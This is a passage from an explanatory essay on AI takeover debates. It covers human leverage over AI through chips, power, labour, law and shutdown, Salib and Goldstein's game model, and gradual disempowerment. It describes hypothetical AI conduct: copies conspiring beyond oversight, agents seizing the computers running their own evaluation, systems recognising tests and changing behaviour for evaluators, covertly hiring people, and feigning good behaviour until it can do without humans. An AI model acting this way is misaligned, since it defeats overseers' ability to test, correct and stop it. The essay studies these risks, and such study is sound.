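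Both sides could avoid this by naming the tasks in advance. If models matched experts on open research questions without training on scored examples of that kind of work, judgement would no longer look like a separate human strength. The opposite view would look doubtful if developers trained several generations of models on a good measure of research quality and people with the same information and time still did better.

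Developers do not yet have such a measure, but AI reviewers might provide one. They rejected most of the Opus 4.8 agents' drafts and raised many of the faults that the human graders later found, although they buried the serious ones among minor complaints. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. A better test would give AI reviewers a mix of strong and weak unpublished papers and compare their rankings with those of experts. It would then compare the rankings with how well the findings held up years later. If the AI reviewers ranked the papers as well as the experts, developers could use their verdicts to train models in research judgement, and the human lead might shrink as it did in forecasting.

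## 2022 to 2026: what people control outside the contest

AI systems could overtake people in research judgement too and still depend on them, because the systems run on computers that people own, power and repair. This dependence gives people leverage that no contest on equal terms can measure. Much of the debate about the danger from advanced AI is about how much this leverage would help against a more capable opponent, and how long people will keep it.

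### Whether greater ability would decide a conflict

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems could overpower people without being smarter than them. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so the computers that trained the first human-level system could then run many copies of it. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* puts his estimate at up to hundreds of millions of copies for a year. In his scenario, the copies conspire where people cannot oversee them, then gather their resources at sites people cannot interfere with.

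More recent figures suggest fewer copies that think faster. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects that the computers used to train a model around 2027 will be able to run millions of copies of it, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. One million such copies would do as much thinking as 10 to 100 million people. Amodei adds that the copies may have to wait for the physical world. If a project takes ten days of thinking and ten days of waiting for laboratory results, thinking 100 times as fast shortens it only from 20 days to 10.1.

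Running many copies of a model also helps only if the copies work well together. The Claude agents in the 2026 student cyber defence final outnumbered each student team but finished behind six of them. Later models may coordinate better.

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman doubted that greater intelligence would be decisive. They distinguished short-range tasks, which someone can check when the work is done, such as designing a bridge, from long-range ones, such as leading a company for a decade. They expected AI to surpass people at many short-range tasks, but argued that an AI system with long-range plans would face people equipped with short-range AI tools. They imagined one firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and another run entirely by AI, and thought the second would have little or no advantage.

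Barak and Edelman's main reason was that noise limits long-term planning. A better weather model greatly improves forecasts for the next few days but barely improves forecasts for a day several months away. Business and politics also depend on many people who are hard to predict. They cited scores from Swedish army entrance examinations, on which the heads of large companies averaged 6.7 and doctors 7.4, although the company heads earned three times as much. They argued that companies would choose cleverer leaders if quick thinking were the key to leadership.

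They also thought long-range skill would be hard to train. If each step of a plan had a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, a system would complete a ten-step plan 60% of the time but a 100-step plan only 0.6% of the time. It would rarely have a successful long plan to learn from.

The Swedish scores are weak evidence because they cover only the range of human ability, and a much larger gap might have different effects. The two kinds of task are also hard to separate. One reader of the essay objected that good scientists and engineers need long-term plans too, so an AI system that became good at research might learn long-term planning in the process.

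Later results are mixed. Barak and Edelman were sceptical that intelligence helps much with manipulating people, but AI systems have since out-persuaded elite debaters in text conversations. AI systems have also matched the best human forecasters, but not clearly passed them. This could mean that forecasting has a ceiling near expert level, or that AI is still improving and happened to draw level in 2026. Barak has become more worried. The blogger thezvi, in *Being Against Handoverism*, reports that Barak thinks people can keep control with the help of AI systems they trust, but would quickly lose it on the current path.

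Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questioned the comparison behind many of these arguments, that AI is to people as people are to other animals. Grace pointed out that people do not dominate the planet through individual intelligence alone. They get most of their power from knowledge and institutions that others built up, so a very clever person raised alone in a forest would not invent a rifle. AI systems could gain much of this advantage too, because they can learn from most of what people have written and one copy can pass on its findings to the others. Institutions are harder to copy, since an AI system can read everything about banking and still have no bank that will lend to it.

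In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly distinguished a system's capability from its power to change the world around it. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises their prediction that control will stay mainly with people and organisations, and that more and more jobs will consist of directing AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called advanced AI transformative and expected its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects.

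That prediction depends partly on what people choose to do. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor (2025) and the team behind a well-known AI takeover scenario recommend that nobody give AI autonomous control of critical systems. If organisations ignored that advice because AI was faster or cheaper, slow change elsewhere would not protect them.

### The 2026 dispute over a military takeover

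Paul Christiano, who used to lead safety work at the US government's main AI agency, gave a much more alarming estimate in November 2026. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a one in three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the US government within a year if development does not slow down. In a series of lectures, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) put the chance of a takeover at about 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He said no model or historical record supports any particular number.

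Christiano's evidence included an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their own evaluation. He argued that the agents had followed nearly the same path as a takeover attempt. But they had no ambition to take over completely and did not treat people as obstacles. The incident therefore shows that agents can seize computers, but not that they could defeat an army.

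Jake Steckler focuses on that gap in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026). He writes that AI could gain military power by taking over existing weapons, building its own, or getting armed forces to stand down through threats or persuasion. As a US Army company commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He says AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with complete control of the internet and the power grid, because the equipment was locked up and offline and needed people to operate it.

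He also doubts that the US military could hand over its weapons to AI quickly. Some of its cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and its nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019.

Steckler argues that a takeover would need so many unlikely steps that the worst outcomes are improbable. If it needed five independent steps, each with a 50% chance, the overall chance would be about 3%. But the steps are probably not independent, because an AI system capable enough to take over one company would be more likely to manage the next step too. If all five depended entirely on whether such a system existed, the overall chance would stay at 50%. The real figure could be anywhere between the two, so it matters which steps people can block separately.

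### Chips, power and data centres

A model is a file of numbers that does nothing until it runs on a computer. The largest models need many advanced chips and a steady supply of electricity and cooling. People own the data centers and can cut the power, and a government can send soldiers or bomb the site. In *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, Liron Shapira debated this with the security entrepreneur Zack Korman, who was confident that people would easily beat "a country of Einsteins in a data center". Korman said the president could order a drone strike if a company lost control. Shapira thought a billion minds working at ten times human speed could take over, and he didn't see anyone at the AI companies who had a button to stop them.

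This control weakens as copies spread. Bombing one data centre does nothing to a copy in another country, and running a trained model takes far fewer chips than training it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which depend on enriched uranium. Even with that bottleneck, limiting their spread has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. They argue that AI has no equivalent material and that a rival state can match the leading models within months. They regard US chip export controls as a modest measure that may help preserve a lead but does much less to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

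Cutting the power also becomes more disruptive as more work depends on AI. If a data centre runs only a research experiment, its owner loses some time and money when it is switched off. If it also runs hospital records and payments, officials have to decide whether the danger justifies stopping those too, possibly before they know how serious it is.

### Physical work and repair

Data centres, power stations, and the mines and factories that supply them need people to run them. Astral Codex Ten's *How Could AI Kill All Humans?* points out that even if an AI system killed everyone with a biological weapon, the electricity would soon fail and the system would stop working. This would not deter a system that did not care about its own survival, but a system with long-term goals would have a reason to keep people alive and working, at least until it could do without them.

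The same piece describes how such a system could wait, behaving well while companies used it to replace human workers. Any people who kept their jobs would rely on it for most of the real work. For ordinary commercial reasons, people might also build the robots that ended their own leverage. A shortage of robots would therefore delay a conflict but not necessarily prevent one.

AI systems can also get physical work done without robots by paying or persuading people to do it. A worker who receives a normal equipment order may have no reason to suspect that it comes from an AI system acting against its owner. Steckler lists this possibility among the ways AI might build weapons, but a large weapons programme would need many people and a lot of material, which would be harder to hide than one order.

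Withdrawing human labour works only if enough people take part, and it hurts them as well. Engineers who stopped running a power station to disable an AI system would also cut off electricity to nearby homes. A smaller group, such as the technicians at one data centre, could act with less harm to everyone else, but the owner could replace them or move the work to another site.

### Law, ownership and money

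AI systems generally cannot own property, sign contracts in their own name or bring a lawsuit. Claudius, Anthropic's AI shopkeeper, set prices and ordered stock, but the shop and its money belonged to people. A bank can freeze an account that an AI system uses, and a court can order the system's owner to stop using the system. These legal limits make it harder for an AI system to rent computers or hire people openly.

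But the limits matter less if a person or company acts on the system's behalf. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano warned a hostile AI system could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. Company directors could also hand over so many decisions that their ownership made little practical difference. They would still have the right to overrule the system, but might not understand the business well enough to use that right.

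A dispute between the US government and Anthropic shows how dependence on AI could reverse this kind of leverage. The Department of War declared the company a supply chain risk after it refused to drop its limits on the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. If the order stands, military contractors will have to keep Anthropic's Claude out of their Pentagon work. Patel argued in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* that the government could do this because AI was not yet essential. If every large technology company relied on AI for nearly all its products, many would rather give up a military contract than the AI.

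Suppose a company earns 2% of its revenue from the Pentagon, and the government orders it to drop its AI supplier. If doing so would cost the company 1% of its revenue, it will probably obey. If AI has become so useful that dropping the supplier would cost 30%, the company will probably give up the Pentagon contract instead, even though the government's legal power is the same.

People were on both sides of that dispute, and the AI system itself was not trying to gain anything. But an AI system could benefit from the same dependence without winning legal rights, because its users would resist an order to switch it off.

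### The power to train, test, copy or stop a system

Developers decide what to train a model on and which version to release. They can also retrain it or stop running it, and a government can order them to do so. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* reports that in 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those who work for the company, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer.

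This shows that people can quickly withdraw even a leading commercial model. However, the company obeyed the order and controlled the computers that ran the models, so the case is weak evidence that people could stop a system that had copied itself elsewhere or was working to keep itself running. Customers whom the order did not cover also lost access.

Slowing AI development might take fewer people than running a data centre. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, told Reed that agreement among fewer than ten people might be enough, including the heads of AI companies and a few national leaders. But he added that the company heads do not want to act alone. A company that stopped alone would be at a disadvantage, because the others could carry on and take the lead. Christiano describes a particularly bad version of this problem, in which the United States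 concludes that development has become unsafe after a rival country has already obtained the technology.

Theft makes that situation more likely. In an interview quoted in thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano warned that if a company delayed releasing a very powerful system for safety, the system might leak or be stolen. Better security would therefore make it easier to stop. It would also help developers remain the only ones able to copy a system, since anyone else who has the file can copy it too.

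Testing gives people leverage only if a system behaves during a test as it will afterwards. Gibbs reports Christiano's warning that AI systems can recognise tests and change their behaviour to suit the evaluator. A developer might then release a system it would have stopped if it had seen the system's normal behaviour. Developers could also lose influence over training by letting AI do too much of it. Amodei, quoted by thezvi, wrote that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive leading models without meaningful human supervision.

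Stopping an AI system early is less disruptive because less depends on it, but there is also less evidence that stopping is necessary. The evidence may be stronger later, but by then an AI system might be able to confuse people about who is at fault. If a government tried to shut AI down by force, Christiano said, an ordinary person might not be able to tell a dangerous AI system from a government abusing its power. He therefore wants companies to stop training larger and smarter models now, while they build the means to slow down later.

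Kapoor and Narayanan are wary of such measures because they think emergency restrictions burden companies for harms that may never occur and bypass normal democratic checks. They prefer to make society more resilient, so that its safety does not depend on one point of control. The two approaches are partly compatible, since better security at AI companies would help with both. The two sides disagree about whether society will have time to adapt after the first serious failures.

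### Salib and Goldstein's model

People can use the controls described above to threaten an AI system, but a threat can also give the system a reason to attack first. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein analysed this problem in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They modelled it as a game between people and AI systems with human-level abilities and goals that conflict with people's. Each side can leave the other alone or try to disempower it permanently.

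Suppose peace is worth 3 to each side. If only one side attacks, it gets 5 and the victim gets 0. If both attack, the damage leaves each with 1. People's payoff comes first in each pair:

| | AI leaves people alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People leave AI alone** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **People attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If AI leaves people alone, people get 5 by attacking and 3 by keeping the peace. If AI attacks, they get 1 by attacking too and 0 by keeping the peace. Attacking is better for people in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to AI. So both sides attack and get 1, although both could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and any payoffs in the same order would give the same result.

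Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as companies can. People and AI could then make many small deals over a long period, and a side that attacked would lose the gains from future deals. A promise of peace would not be enough, because each side would still gain by breaking it. They argue that a right for AI not to suffer needless harm, like the protection that some animals have, would not be enough either. Their argument is about human safety and does not depend on whether AI systems have feelings.

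If continuing trade adds 3 to each side's payoff from peace, the game becomes:

| | AI leaves people alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People leave AI alone** | 6, 6 | 0, 5 |
| **People attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Peace is now the best reply to peace, because it gives 6 and attacking gives 5. But attacking is still the best reply to an attack, so each side needs enough confidence that the other will keep the peace. If people think the chance that AI will do so is p, they expect 6p from peace and 5p + 1 × (1 − p), or 4p + 1, from attacking. Peace is better if p is above 50%. If trade adds only 2.5, the threshold rises to about 67%. If trade adds less than 2, attacking is better whatever the other side does.

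A serious objection to the last case is that trade protects people only as long as AI gains a lot from it, and those gains may shrink once machines can do everything people do. Economists usually reply that two sides can do better by trading than by ignoring each other, even if one is better at every task, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively well. But this does not show that trade is better than taking the other side's land and power stations, or that people would earn enough from it to live on.

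The proposal would also weaken people's control over law and money. An AI system with its own property could lawfully buy chips, hire workers and pay for lobbying, which would all help it in a later conflict. Supporters can reply that a hostile system might get those things illegally anyway, and that one with a legal way to pursue its goals has more to lose. The strength of this reply depends on how well people can prevent illegal purchases, and the proposal would take away some of their power to do so.

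Courts would also have trouble enforcing the law against AI systems. If an AI system breaks a contract and makes a thousand copies of itself, a judge has to decide which one owes damages. Fines deter only a system that cares about keeping its property. The model also treats people and AI as two united players, but some people might side with AI against other people, and AI systems with different goals might fight each other.

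The payoffs assume that each side has a real chance of winning. If people could safely switch off every AI system, they would have no need to trade for peace. If AI could win without much loss, trade would have to be extremely valuable to deter it from fighting. These rights would help most while the two sides are fairly evenly matched, and nobody knows how long that would last.

### Losing leverage without a conflict

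Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control without any AI system attacking or planning to. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because voters and customers demand it and partly, Kulveit and colleagues argue, because these institutions need people to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI can meet those needs more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to look after people.

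Suppose a government raises $80 billion of its $100 billion revenue by taxing wages. A strike by half the workforce could cost it up to $40 billion a year, so it has a strong reason to listen to the strikers. If most revenue later comes from AI companies and wage taxes bring in only $10 billion, the same strike costs at most $5 billion a year. Workers still have the right to strike, but they have lost most of their leverage without anyone having to defeat them.

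Kulveit and colleagues expect people's loss of control in one area to speed up losses in others. People might vote to protect human jobs, for example, but companies that profit from AI could spend some of that money on changing laws and public opinion. Anyone who refused to replace people with AI would risk losing out to competitors who were willing to. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss of control could become effectively irreversible, because people would no longer have the economic or political power to undo it.

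In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball makes a similar argument about companies. If human managers only slow a business down, its owners have a strong incentive to stop intervening, and competition pushes other owners to do the same. He leaves open whether people would end up rich and well cared for or increasingly irrelevant.

Many AI developers say they do not want this. Amodei calls turning over government to AI "a terrible idea", but distinguishes it from letting AI complete particular tasks, such as designing a drug or writing software. The distinction is sensible for any one task, but it helps less against gradual disempowerment, which could result from thousands of decisions to delegate a task, each reasonable by itself.

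The main reason to doubt the argument is that people would still vote and own the companies. Shareholders who no longer work can dismiss directors, and voters can tax AI profits and distribute the money. These powers might last a long time if AI spreads slowly and governments use the delay to reform. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan noted that US unemployment was below 5% and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI.

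Those figures show that employers still needed people, but they would not show whether people who kept their jobs had lost influence. A minister who relies on AI to draft every policy, estimate its cost and answer objections still has the authority to refuse the advice, but may have no alternative without staff who can prepare one.
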